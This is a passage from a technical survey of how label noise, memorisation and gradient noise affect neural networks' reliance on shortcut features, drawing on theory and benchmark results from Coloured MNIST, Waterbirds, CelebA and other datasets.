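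The left side is the extra weight that the core feature needs, and the right side is the extra memorising that the shortcut needs. Suppose that C is 1 and the core feature needs 60 units more than the shortcut. With clean labels, the shortcut solution needs 100 units for memorisation, so the core solution's total is 40 units lower. At a flip rate of 25%, the shortcut solution needs only 50 more units for memorisation than the core solution, so the shortcut solution's total is 10 units lower. At 40%, it is 40 units lower. The two totals are equal at a flip rate of 20%.

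Label noise therefore only weakens the core feature's one advantage in this comparison, its ability to explain the conflict set. Noise alone doesn't create a preference for the shortcut. If the core feature needed no more weight than the shortcut, the core solution would still be favored at every flip rate below 50%.

More data has the opposite effect, because the right side of the inequality grows with n. In the example with 25% flips, the core solution becomes cheaper again above 1,200 examples, provided the features' own weights stay the same. Qiao and Low also prove that with unlimited data the best predictor remains at least as accurate as the shortcut at any flip rate below 50%, so the problem comes from training sets small enough to memorise.

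The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The classifier is linear, and the core and shortcut features occupy separate coordinates.
- The core feature needs more weight than the shortcut. This is plausible for a digit's shape and its colour, but it is hard to measure in a real network.
- There are far more nuisance dimensions than examples, so that the classifier can memorise any example at about the same price and without affecting the others.
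- Training reaches the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent approaches this solution very slowly, with the weights growing only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so a real training run may stop well short of it.

The theorem also compares only the two pure solutions, and a classifier that mixes both features may have a smaller norm than either, as Qiao and Low acknowledge. They show that there is no reason to expect training to end at the pure core solution, not that it will end at the pure shortcut. The argument doesn't depend on mini-batches, so it also applies to full-batch training.

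### A simulation with equally strong features

Qiao and Low tested the theory with logistic regression on 1,000 synthetic examples. Each example had 3,000 nuisance dimensions and five dimensions each for the core feature and the shortcut. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues, they gave the two features the same noise variance, so the shortcut was not the clearer signal. The shortcut agreed with the true label 99% of the time.

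As the flip rate rose, error increased much more in the minority groups than in the majority groups, and the decision boundary tilted towards the shortcut. The shortcut-only solution had the larger norm when labels were clean, but the smaller one when there was enough noise. Adding training data reduced error in all groups despite the noise. The results were similar after a random projection mixed the coordinates, so they don't depend on each feature having its own coordinates.

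The simulation supports the predictions about noise and sample size, but the counting argument may not fully explain it. At this level of agreement, the shortcut solution has to memorise only ten more examples than the core solution with clean labels, and five more with 25% flips. The features were equally strong, so they should need similar weights, and the core solution should then have kept a slight advantage.

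### Methods that resist memorisation

If memorising wrong labels increases reliance on the shortcut, a training method that hinders memorisation should reduce that reliance. Qiao and Low argue that some methods for *domain generalisation* hinder memorisation unintentionally. These methods train on data from several environments and aim for good accuracy in new ones. Besides IRM, the study covered V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group or environment, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples without any such penalty.

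To see how IRM might hinder memorisation, take an example with label 1. Let φ be the network's output and σ(φ) the probability it assigns to that label. IRM multiplies the ordinary gradient by

α(φ) = 1 + 2λφ[σ(φ) + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)) − 1],

where λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 100, this factor is negative for outputs between about 0.01 and 1.26, which correspond to probabilities from just over 50% to 78%. In that range, each step makes the network *less* confident in the given label. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can get past this barrier. Their calculation treats each environment as a single example, however, while the real penalty depends on an average over many.

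V-REx has a similar effect at the level of environments. It reverses the gradient for any environment whose loss is more than 1/(2λ) below the average, a threshold of 0.005 at λ = 100. If the network memorises examples in one environment, that environment's loss falls, and the reversed gradient may then undo the memorisation. GroupDRO does not reverse gradients, though its focus on the worst group can slow memorisation for a while.

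The table shows the test accuracy of small convolutional networks trained on Coloured MNIST with different flip rates. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The last column gives the share of wrong training labels that the networks reproduced.

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 25% flips | Wrong labels reproduced (25% flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.1% | 77.8% | 39.5% | 74.5% |
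| Mixup | 97.3% | 82.3% | 24.7% | 77.7% |
| GroupDRO | 97.3% | 84.5% | 48.3% | 54.5% |
| V-REx | 96.7% | 84.1% | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| IRM | 96.8% | 86.5% | 73.2% | 26.8% |

With clean labels, standard training did about as well as the other methods. An accuracy of 97.1% in this environment implies a shortcut bias of only about 0.03, even though colour agreed with 85% of the training labels. Much of the well-known failure on Coloured MNIST therefore seems to depend on the label noise. However, Qiao and Low chose the settings for every method using validation data from the test environment, which favours networks that rely less on colour.

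The results at a 25% flip rate don't isolate the effect of memorisation. If the colours follow the flipped labels, as in the original recipe, colour predicts the labels better than shape does at this rate. A colour-only classifier would also reproduce 85% of the wrong labels without memorising any, so the last column partly measures reliance on colour. The results at 10% are more informative because shape is the better predictor under either recipe. A shape-only classifier would score at least 90%, even if the test labels were equally noisy, and standard training scored at least 12 points below that.

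When training was extended from 5,000 to 20,000 steps with 25% of labels flipped, standard training, Mixup and GroupDRO all memorised the wrong labels. IRM and V-REx largely did not, although memorising every label would also have satisfied their penalties. Not all domain-generalisation methods resist noise. Fish, which aligns gradients from different environments, scored 37.7% at the 25% flip rate, slightly below standard training.

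### Real images and text

The advantage of IRM and V-REx mostly disappeared on more realistic data. Qiao and Low created Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ by splitting Waterbirds and CelebA into two environments each, one with twice as many minority examples as the other. They then flipped some of the training labels and fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds+, no flips | 10% | 25% | CelebA+, no flips | 10% | 25% |
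|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.5% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 71.7% | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| Mixup | 79.8% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 71.1% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| GroupDRO | 82.6% | 65.6% | 51.2% | 71.9% | 61.7% | 57.0% |
| V-REx | 78.3% | 66.6% | 51.9% | 73.9% | 69.9% | 50.0% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 63.3% | 47.8% | 75.4% | 62.4% | 53.0% |

No method was reliably better than standard training. V-REx was 4.5 points ahead on CelebA+ with 10% flips, but 5 points behind with 25%. Results were also mixed in a similar test on detecting toxic online comments. With 25% flips, worst-group accuracy was 52.5% for standard training, 54.9% for V-REx and 50.3% for IRM.

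Qiao and Low also used four image collections in which the test environment was new to the network, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons. With 25% of labels flipped, IRM did worse than standard training on all four, by 1.0 to 4.1 points. Mixup, which had the lowest score on Coloured MNIST at that flip rate, matched or beat standard training on all four.

These experiments also give little evidence that label noise increased reliance on the shortcut. The theory predicts that minority groups should lose the most accuracy, but on Waterbirds+, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the worst-group accuracy of standard training by 16.9 points and its average accuracy by 16.8. On CelebA+, the worst group lost 6.3 points and the average fell by 15.7. The noise seems to have made the networks worse at the task in general. With 25% of the labels flipped, worst-group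 accuracy was so close to the 50% expected from guessing that it is weak evidence of which features the networks used.

The benchmarks also don't fairly test whether resistance to label noise is useful, because IRM and V-REx showed hardly any resistance on them. On Waterbirds+ with 25% of labels flipped, networks trained with IRM reproduced 38.7% of the wrong labels and those trained with V-REx reproduced 37.8%, compared with 35.1% for standard training. On Coloured MNIST, both methods had reproduced far fewer wrong labels than standard training.

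Qiao and Low offer three explanations. First, pretrained networks have less opportunity to memorise because they need fewer training steps and are trained with data augmentation and early stopping. Second, the shortcut may not be the easier feature in real data. In CelebA, a person's gender could be harder to recognise than blond hair, and the inequality would give no reason to expect a network to rely on the shortcut. Third, IRM and V-REx need environments that differ clearly in how well the shortcut works. The difference was ten percentage points in Coloured MNIST, but less than two in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+. Qiao and Low also warn that their search over training settings was limited, since their GroupDRO results on the original Waterbirds and CelebA were well below published ones.

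*Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) also notes that few studies have looked at label noise and domain generalisation together. It finds that label noise makes domain-generalisation methods less effective, and reports that a method designed to handle both problems improves results by up to 12.5% on seven datasets.

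## 2019–2026: which solutions gradient noise selects

The memorisation argument is based on the assumption that training ends at the minimum-norm solution. That is reasonable for a linear classifier without gradient noise, but noise can change where training ends. A large network has many solutions that fit every training label, and noise that persists after the loss reaches its minimum keeps moving the weights from one solution to another. Theoretical work since 2019 has found that the weights tend to move towards solutions with fewer features or fewer active neurons. Whether this reduces reliance on a shortcut depends on which feature the simpler solution uses.

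### How label noise moves the weights

The clearest results concern label-noise SGD, which adds fresh noise to the labels at each step. The zero-loss solutions are like the floor of a valley. Ordinary SGD stops there because its noise vanishes along with the errors, but label noise keeps pushing the weights up the sides, and the gradient pulls them back. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that this jitter also makes the weights drift slowly along the floor.

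The drift is easy to derive for a single training example. Let f be the network's output and ½(f − y)² the loss. At each step, the noise adds a random ε with variance σ² to the label y. Let s be the position along the valley floor and z the displacement across it. Near the floor, the loss is about ½H(s)z². The curvature H is large where the valley is narrow, and it equals the squared length of ∇f, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

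1. Each step changes z to (1 − ηH)z + ηε√H. The variance of z settles at ησ²/(2 − ηH), or about ησ²/2 for a small learning rate. The curvature drops out because narrow parts of the valley have both stronger noise and a stronger pull back to the floor.
2. At displacement z, the loss has a slope of ½H′(s)z² along the valley. The average of this slope over the fluctuations in z is ¼ησ²H′(s).
3. This is also the slope of ¼ησ²H(s), so the weights drift as though the loss contained that extra term.

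With many examples and batches of size B, the extra term becomes

(ησ²/4B) × the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² over the training examples.

Label noise therefore penalises solutions whose outputs are sensitive to small changes in the weights. *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) derives a regularising effect proportional to the same average.

A network with only two weights shows the drift exactly. Let its output be the product uv, and train it to output 1. The zero-loss solutions form the curve uv = 1, and the penalty is proportional to u² + v², which is 4.25 at u = 2 and v = ½, but only 2 at u = v = 1. Let e = uv − 1 − ε be the error on the noisy label. One step changes u to u − ηev and v to v − ηeu, and multiplying out gives

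new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (u² − v²).

Unless the steps are very large, every error, positive or negative, makes the two weights more equal in size. Without label noise, the error e goes to zero and any remaining imbalance is permanent. With η = 0.1 and labels shifted by ±1, the average of e² is at least 1, so the imbalance shrinks by at least 1% per step on average, and less than a tenth of it remains after 230 steps.

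Blanc and colleagues' theorem covers only a short stretch of this drift. Damian, Ma and Lee extended it in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), proving that label-noise SGD started near a zero-loss solution eventually comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus the penalty. Momentum strengthens the penalty, tenfold at the common setting of 0.9. But their argument doesn't carry over to every kind of gradient noise. In general, the noise may not reduce any fixed quantity, and they give an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever.

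### Why the penalty favours sparse solutions

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, studied a model in which the penalty takes a familiar form. Its output is

f(x) = v₁²x₁ + v₂²x₂ + … ,

so it computes a linear function of the inputs with weights wₖ = vₖ². The derivative of f with respect to vₖ is 2vₖxₖ. The average squared gradient is therefore

4 × the sum of wₖmₖ,

where mₖ is the average of xₖ² over the training examples. If every input has an average square of 1, the penalty is just four times the total weight. A penalty on *squared* weights, as in the minimum-norm solution, hardly discourages small weights, so it tends to spread the work over many inputs. A penalty on the total weight discourages small weights as much as large ones and tends to set many of them to exactly zero.

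Suppose there are 100 training examples with labels of +1 or −1. One input always equals the label. Each of another 100 inputs is unique to one example, where it is ten times the label, and is zero in all others, so its average square is also 1. A model can fit the labels by giving the shared input a weight of 1, or by memorising the examples with a weight of 0.1 on each of the other inputs. The squared weights add up to 1 in both cases, so the minimum-norm solution combines the two fits equally and outputs only half the correct value on a new example. The total weight is 1 for the shared input and 10 for memorisation, so label noise favours the solution that uses the shared input alone.

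HaoChen and colleagues proved that label-noise SGD recovers the correct sparse weights in this model, even from large initial weights. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, strong label noise and a learning rate that drops twice. The number of examples required grows roughly with the square of the number of relevant inputs, but only logarithmically with the total number of inputs. In a simulation with 100 inputs, five of them relevant, and 40 examples, both label noise and mini-batch noise gave better solutions than full-batch training. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction did not help and eventually made the weights diverge.

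The difference is that label noise moves each vₖ in proportion to its current size. Consider a number that starts at 1 and randomly grows or shrinks by 10% at each step. Its mean stays at 1, but one gain and one loss multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so its median falls to about 0.007 after 1,000 steps. Unneeded weights shrink towards zero in the same way, while the gradient keeps the needed ones from shrinking. Noise of constant size doesn't have this effect, because it moves small weights as far as large ones.

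Experiments on image networks are consistent with this. In a large-batch run on CIFAR-100, HaoChen and colleagues found that well-tuned Gaussian noise improved validation error by about 2%, while label noise improved it by about 15% and matched small-batch training. Damian and colleagues started a CIFAR-10 network from two solutions that fit all the training labels but did poorly on test data. One came from full-batch training and had 76% test accuracy, and the other came from a network that had first memorised random labels and had 48%. When they flipped each label with probability 0.2 at every step, training from the first solution reached the accuracy of ordinary mini-batch training, and training from the second came within 1% of it.

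Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, measured sparsity by counting how many neurons respond to a typical input. On a synthetic task, they replaced the label with a random one in 20% of the steps. The number of active neurons fell from about 94 to 47 out of 240, and test error fell from 49% to 21%. When all the labels were random, either the networks' weights shrank to almost nothing or their neurons stopped responding.

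### Fresh flips and fixed flips

The finding that label noise gives the shortcut an advantage concerned fixed wrong labels, which a network can memorise, so it need not contradict these benefits.

Blanc and colleagues point out that label-noise SGD is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, once with its label raised by a fixed amount and once with it lowered by the same amount. A network gives only one output for each input, so it can't fit both copies. The best it can do is output their average, which is the clean label. This leaves an error on each copy, so the gradient noise continues.

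Randomly flipping labels works similarly. If each label flips with probability 25% at every step, an example appears with its correct label about 75 times in 100 passes through the data, so the loss is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 75%. If the flips are chosen once and kept, a quarter of the examples always have the wrong label, and the loss on those examples is lowest when the network is certain of the wrong label.

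In the earlier comparison with 1,000 examples, fixed flips at this rate halved the number of extra examples the shortcut solution must memorise, from 100 to 50. Fresh flips leave it at 100, because each example in the conflict set still contradicts the shortcut three times out of four. They only lower the confidence the network needs, for all examples alike.

Fixed label flips can have a similar benefit for a while. Until the network memorises the wrong labels, they cause large errors, which make the mini-batch gradient noisier. That noise may favour sparse solutions at first, but the labels may later force the network to memorise them.

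### Sparse features without added label noise

Practitioners seldom perturb labels at every step, so it matters whether mini-batch noise has the same effect. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, rewrote SGD as full-batch training with label noise. When SGD picks one of n examples, its step equals a full-batch step in which the chosen example's label is changed to make its error n times larger, and the other labels are set to the network's current outputs so that their errors are zero. The variance of this label noise is proportional to the training loss, so the noise normally fades as the network fits the data.

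A large learning rate can sustain gradient noise. The weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss instead of settling, and the loss levels off well above zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjectured that SGD in this phase behaves like training with constant label noise, and that it therefore finds sparse features before a lower learning rate lets it fit the data. This may be a second reason a large initial learning rate helps, besides the order of learning that Li, Wei and Ma described.

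They first tested the idea on a model similar to HaoChen and colleagues', with 80 examples and 200 inputs, 20 of them relevant. The longer the learning rate stayed high, the sparser the solution and the lower the test loss. SGD with a small learning rate did worse, and full-batch training with a large one did not generally find the sparsest solution, so both the large steps and the noise seem necessary.

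The same pattern appeared in DenseNet image networks trained without weight decay. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the share of a layer's neurons that were active for a typical image, counting neurons with nearly identical responses as one. Near the output, the share was typically 50–60% with small learning rates and 10–20% with large ones. In the basic setting on CIFAR-100, test error also fell, from 60% to 35%. They caution that this correlation doesn't show that one change caused the other. Too much noise can also hurt, as on a small regression task where an even larger learning rate left the network unable to fit all the training points.

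Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) proved in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD* that, in linear networks, mini-batch training shrinks the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs faster than full-batch training does. For example, if full-batch training reduces a weight by 10% at each step, 81% of it is left after two steps. If mini-batch training reduces it by 5% in one step and 15% in the next, the average reduction is the same, but only 80.75% is left. The extra shrinkage is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size (η/B).

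This small difference matters because full-batch training often stops shrinking these weights too early. Once the later layers ignore a neuron, its first-layer weights receive no gradient and stop changing. Mini-batch training can keep shrinking them if the errors don't vanish, either because the labels are noisy or because the model can't fit the data exactly. In experiments on synthetic functions and MNIST, networks trained with different batch sizes reached similar losses, but smaller batches made the first layer concentrate more on the relevant inputs. The effect isn't guaranteed in ReLU networks, where some irrelevant weights can grow.

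This result has little bearing on shortcuts, because in the theorem an input is irrelevant only if it is uncorrelated with the label in the training data. Colour in Coloured MNIST is strongly correlated with the label, so the theorem gives no reason to expect its weights to shrink. The theorem would apply to a random background pattern, for example.

### From lazy to feature learning

Very wide networks can fit their training data while their weights hardly change. In this *lazy* regime, a network behaves like a linear model built on the features its random initial weights provide. In the *rich*, or feature-learning, regime, the weights change enough to form new features.

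In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues proved that label noise can move a two-layer linear network out of the lazy regime. Much as in the example with u and v, label noise makes the second-layer weights oscillate, and each oscillation tends to shrink the first-layer weights. This shrinking takes time inversely proportional to η²σ². Once the weights in both layers are small, the neurons turn towards the direction that fits the data and grow again. The proof of this second phase uses plain gradient descent, so it doesn't show what happens if the label noise continues.

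Label noise raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5%, and the network kept more of its accuracy after pruning, which removes some of its weights. To test for the change of regime, Zhang and colleagues trained another image network on 64 CIFAR-10 images. Without label noise, its loss closely followed that of a linearised copy, as expected in the lazy regime. With label noise, the two losses moved apart and the first-layer weights shrank.

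Pezeshki and colleagues proved gradient starvation for networks in roughly the lazy regime, so their proof doesn't cover networks that leave that regime and learn new features. But such a network can still learn a feature for colour and neglect shape, even when shape is the core feature.

### Collapse to simpler subnetworks

Noise can also remove features that would have lowered the training loss. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that SGD can't leave certain simple arrangements of weights. If all the weights into and out of a typical neuron are zero, their gradients are also zero, so they stay at zero. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In both cases, the network is equivalent to a smaller one.

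To see when noise pulls a neuron into such a state, let θ be the size of its weights. Suppose the neuron is useful, so that the average gradient makes θ grow at a rate of kθ, and that the gradients of single examples scatter around this average with standard deviation aθ. Both shrink with θ, as in the random growth example above, so the logarithm of θ changes at an average rate of

k − (η/2B)a².

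The neuron therefore dies if η/B exceeds 2k/a². With k = 0.1, a = 20 and a learning rate of 0.1, it dies at a batch size of 128, where the noise term is 0.156, but not at 256, where the noise term is 0.078.

Chen and colleagues report that neurons vanish or become redundant in trained deep networks, and that this collapse improves generalisation in a linear model. But the condition for collapse depends only on k and a, not on whether the neuron's feature is core or shortcut.

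### When the sparser solution is the shortcut

The experiments described above used ordinary test data, on which a shortcut still works, so the effect of sparsity on shortcut reliance has to be inferred from the theory. Sparsity can increase or reduce that reliance.

The earlier example had 100 training examples, each with its own peculiar detail, and one input that always equals the label. We now treat that input as the core feature and add a shortcut input that equals the label in 90 examples and its opposite in the other ten. A shortcut-only solution gives the shortcut a weight of 1 and memorises the ten exceptions with weights of 0.2 each, for a total weight of 3. The core solution needs a total of only 1, so the label-noise penalty favours the core feature.

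Now suppose that no single input shows the core feature, so the model has to add up 16 uncorrelated inputs with a weight of ¼ each. The core solution's total weight is then 4, and the shortcut solution's is still 3. The penalty now favours using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions.

The minimum-norm solution is essentially the same in both cases, because the squares of 16 weights of ¼ add up to 1. It gives the core feature a strength of about 0.40 and the shortcut about 0.24, so it classifies new conflict-set examples correctly, but only narrowly. Label noise makes that solution more secure in the first case but would raise the shortcut bias from 0 to 1 in the second.

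For a model that works directly on pixels, Coloured MNIST looks more like the second case, because a digit's shape is spread over many pixels. A deep network might combine those pixels into a few shape neurons, and then the first case would be the better comparison.

The label-noise penalty also depends on a feature's scale. An input that is five times as large needs a fifth of the weight, but its average square is 25 times as large, so the penalty for using it is five times as large. The minimum-norm solution instead favours larger inputs, because they need less weight. Label noise should therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut that is easy because of its scale, like the one in Bayat and colleagues' model, but increase reliance on one that is easy because it can be read from few inputs.

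Collapse can also remove either the shortcut feature or the intended one. In a model with one neuron for shape and one for colour, equally strong and both close to zero, each neuron adds ½θ² to the output for one class and subtracts it for the other. If a neuron's feature agrees with the given label in a fraction q of the examples, those examples make θ grow and the rest make it shrink. With squared loss, k is 2q − 1 and a² is 4q(1 − q), so the neuron collapses when η/B exceeds (2q − 1)/(2q(1 − q)).

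| Version of Coloured MNIST | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Shape collapses above | Colour collapses above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 100% | 90% | never | 4.4 |
| 25% of labels flipped after colouring | 75% | 70% | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| Original (colour follows flipped labels) | 75% | 85% | 1.3 | 2.7 |

With clean labels, gradient noise can remove only the colour neuron. Random flips bring the two thresholds close together, and in the original dataset the noise removes the shape neuron first. The thresholds are far above the usual values of η/B, which are often below 0.001. They would be lower in a network with larger gradients, but the calculation predicts the order in which the neurons collapse better than it predicts whether they collapse. It also treats each feature separately, whereas in a real network learning one feature changes the gradient for the other.

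## 2024–2026: experiments with noisy labels and noisy inputs

In theory, fixed label noise harms a network when the network memorises it. Experiments since 2024 mostly support this, though few directly measured reliance on a shortcut.

### Better on ordinary data, worse on shifted data

Across many models and training settings, accuracy on ordinary test data tends to rise and fall with OOD accuracy. When this holds, the model with the best ordinary test score is also a good choice for new conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that memorised label noise can reverse the relation.

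Their theory concerns a linear classifier. A few signal coordinates determine the label, the rest are nuisance coordinates, and the shift at test time changes only the nuisance coordinates. Suppose the classifier gives weight to k of these. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each of the k weights has a size between τ and M.
- The shift works against the weights. On average, it lowers the output by at least γ times their total size.
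- The largest positive output, C, is no more than τγk, so the average shift is big enough to reverse it.

If the shift also varies randomly in each coordinate, with a spread of σ, it turns a positive output negative with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

The average push grows in proportion to k, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √k. With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 1, the guaranteed error is 22% for 50 nuisance coordinates and 99% for 100.

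A classifier trained on noisy labels puts weight on the nuisance coordinates because it uses them to memorise the flipped labels. Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with 300 coordinates, only one of which carried signal, and flipped 20% of the labels. Larger training sets raised both ordinary and OOD accuracy when the labels were clean, but with noisy labels they raised ordinary accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels to fit.

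Qiao and Low had found that more data helps despite the noise, but they changed how often the shortcut agreed with the label and did not shift the nuisance coordinates. Sanyal and colleagues moved each nuisance coordinate by an average of 0.25 in the direction opposite to its trained weight, which is close to the worst case. As they turned the shift away from this direction, the relation gradually became positive again.

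The same reversal appeared in two image datasets. On Coloured MNIST, networks of different widths trained until they fit every label showed ordinary and OOD accuracy rising together when there was little label noise, but moving in opposite directions when there was more. Colour was a weak shortcut, since it matched the label in 35% of the images in one training environment and 70% in the other.

The second dataset, FMoW-CS, consists of satellite images labeled by type of site, with the region of the world as the shortcut. In 90% of the training images, the region matched the label according to a fixed pairing. Sanyal and colleagues added label noise with a probability of 50%, fine-tuned about 400 pretrained networks, and tested them on later images from the original dataset.

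| Training data | Fit every training label? | Relation between ordinary and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, shortcut | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy labels, shortcut | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy labels, shortcut | No | Positive, but weaker |
| Noisy labels, no shortcut | – | Almost none |

On this dataset, the reversal therefore required wrong labels, memorisation and a shortcut together. It is only indirect evidence about shortcut reliance, because the comparison is between networks trained on the same noisy data and doesn't measure how much the noise changed any one network's use of the region.

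### Two stages of learning with wrong labels

Networks that had not memorised the noise kept the positive relation, and *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) helps explain why. It analyses a two-layer convolutional network trained by full-batch gradient descent on inputs with two patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed pattern μ multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1). The other contains Gaussian noise that differs from example to example and is unrelated to the label. A constant fraction of the labels, less than half, is wrong throughout training.

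Let γ be the strength of the network's response to the signal, and ρ the strength of its response to the noise patch of one example, which measures how much the network has memorised that example. The output in favour of the given label is then roughly γ + ρ if the label is correct and ρ − γ if it is wrong.

In the first stage, γ outgrows every ρ because all the examples contain the signal and most of the labels are correct. The network assigns every training example, including the mislabelled ones, to its true class.

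The second stage begins when the loss on correctly labelled examples is small. An example's pull on the weights is 1/(1 + exp(output for its given label)). If γ is 2 and every ρ is 1, a correctly labelled example has an output of 3 and a pull of 0.047, while a mislabelled one has an output of −1 and a pull of 0.73, about 15 times as strong. Even if only one label in ten is wrong, the mislabelled examples together now outweigh the correctly labelled ones, so γ falls while the mislabelled examples' own ρ keeps growing. Eventually ρ exceeds γ for a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples, and the network reproduces their wrong labels.

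If training stops at the end of the first stage, the test error is very small when the patches have many more dimensions than there are training examples. If training continues until the loss converges, the error is at least half the flip rate. This lower bound depends on an unusual test set, in which every input reuses the noise patch of a random training example with some fresh noise added, so a network that has memorised a wrong label repeats the mistake when that patch reappears.

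A VGG network, a standard image classifier, went through the same stages when trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against the flipped labels, first fell and then climbed to 100%. Its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels. Maps of which pixels influenced the predictions showed wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but scattered background details at epochs 81 and 121.

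Each "spurious" feature in this analysis occurs in only one example, so none is a shortcut that many examples share. A network would probably learn a shared feature such as colour in the first stage, along with the signal. Early stopping should therefore prevent memorisation, but it won't stop the network from learning colour, and it could even end training before the network has learned the shape.

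### Fresh flips when the signal is weak

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, used almost the same data model to study label-noise gradient descent, the full-batch version of label-noise SGD. The training labels are correct this time, but learning is hard because the signal is weak compared with the noise patches.

Early in training, the response to the signal grows at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖², since every example contributes to it. The memory of one noise patch grows at a rate proportional to σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. The division by n reflects that only one example contributes. Apart from constants, the ratio of the two rates is

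n × SNR², where SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d) is the signal-to-noise ratio.

With 200 examples and an SNR of 0.05, the ratio is 0.5, so memorisation is about twice as fast as learning the signal. When the ratio is small enough, ordinary gradient descent memorises the examples before it learns the signal. The loss and its gradient then vanish, leaving a test error of at least 24%. This resembles gradient starvation, but with memorised details in place of the dominant feature.

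Fresh flips prevent this by limiting memorisation. When the label of a well-memorised example flips, the error is large and the update undoes part of the memory, so memorisation levels off. The network learns the signal from all the examples at once, so flipping a tenth of the labels only slows that learning. The training loss never vanishes, and the signal keeps growing until it dominates. Huang and colleagues prove that the test error is then at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C.

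The proof requires at least about n² dimensions, small initial weights and a small learning rate. The flip rate must also be high enough to make the number of flips predictable, but low enough not to obscure the signal. In a simulation with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 10% flips, ordinary training brought the loss close to zero but did poorly on test data. With fresh flips, the loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily.

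Huang and colleagues also added noise of varying strength to the fine detail of CIFAR-10 images. Training with label noise gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, and the advantage grew as the input noise got stronger. This suggests that noisy inputs encourage harmful memorisation, though the images had no added shortcut, unlike those in Li, Gai and Zhang's noisy-input experiment.

### Pretraining on wrong labels

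Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, reported that even a fixed set of wrong labels can make a network use more complex features, if it is used only at the start of training. They first trained networks on data with 10% of the labels flipped, until the networks fit those labels well, then continued training with the original labels.

They measured reliance on a feature much as Shah and colleagues had, by shuffling it among the test examples. Lower accuracy after shuffling meant more reliance. One dataset combined a linear feature with slab features. In another, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of one of two kinds of clothing, and the digit was the easier feature.

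| Data | Shuffled feature | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, noisy pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs | Linear feature | 50.3% | 64.2% |
| Slabs | A slab feature | 100% | 91.6% |
| Digit always matches the label | Digit | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Digit always matches the label | Clothing | 98.3% | 88.6% |
| Digit matches 95% of the time | Digit | 93.1% | 81.2% |
| Digit matches 95% of the time | Clothing | 56.5% | 57.2% |

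The slab results support the claim, since the networks relied less on the linear feature and more on the others while still classifying all the training and test examples correctly. Label smoothing, which replaces each hard label with a mixture of the two classes, had a larger effect, with 75.0% accuracy after shuffling the linear feature. Huang and colleagues point out that label smoothing is equivalent on average to flipping labels at every step.

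The image results are less encouraging. When the digit always matched the label, noisy pretraining made the networks use the clothing a little more, but they still depended almost wholly on the digit. The last two rows are closest to Coloured MNIST, because only the clothing is fully reliable there. In those rows, the standard networks already relied mostly on the clothing, and noisy pretraining made them rely more on the digit. When CIFAR-10 photographs replaced the clothing, noisy pretraining also made the networks use the photographs less. Shuffling the photographs left 92.3% accuracy after noisy pretraining and 87.1% after standard training.

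On Waterbirds, noisy pretraining raised accuracy on images where bird and background disagree, but lowered it where they agree.

| Background matches the label in training | Pretraining | Bird and background agree | They disagree | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 85.2% | 38.5% | 61.9% |
| 100% | Noisy labels | 78.1% | 44.1% | 61.1% |
| 95% | None | 84.1% | 44.4% | 64.3% |
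| 95% | Noisy labels | 77.8% | 46.9% | 62.4% |

The background helps in half of the test set and misleads in the other half, so a network that learned more about the birds should have a higher average accuracy. The average fell slightly, so the networks seem to have used the background less without getting better at recognising birds.

These findings don't contradict the harm from memorised labels, because the wrong labels are gone by the second round of training and affect only its starting point. Vashisht and colleagues suggest that the network gets stuck near the complicated solution it found for the noisy labels. This could explain why it uses a wider range of features, but not why those would be core features. Training on noisy labels first can also give the network a poor starting point, as it did when Damian and colleagues' network first memorised random labels.

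### Telling wrong labels from exceptions

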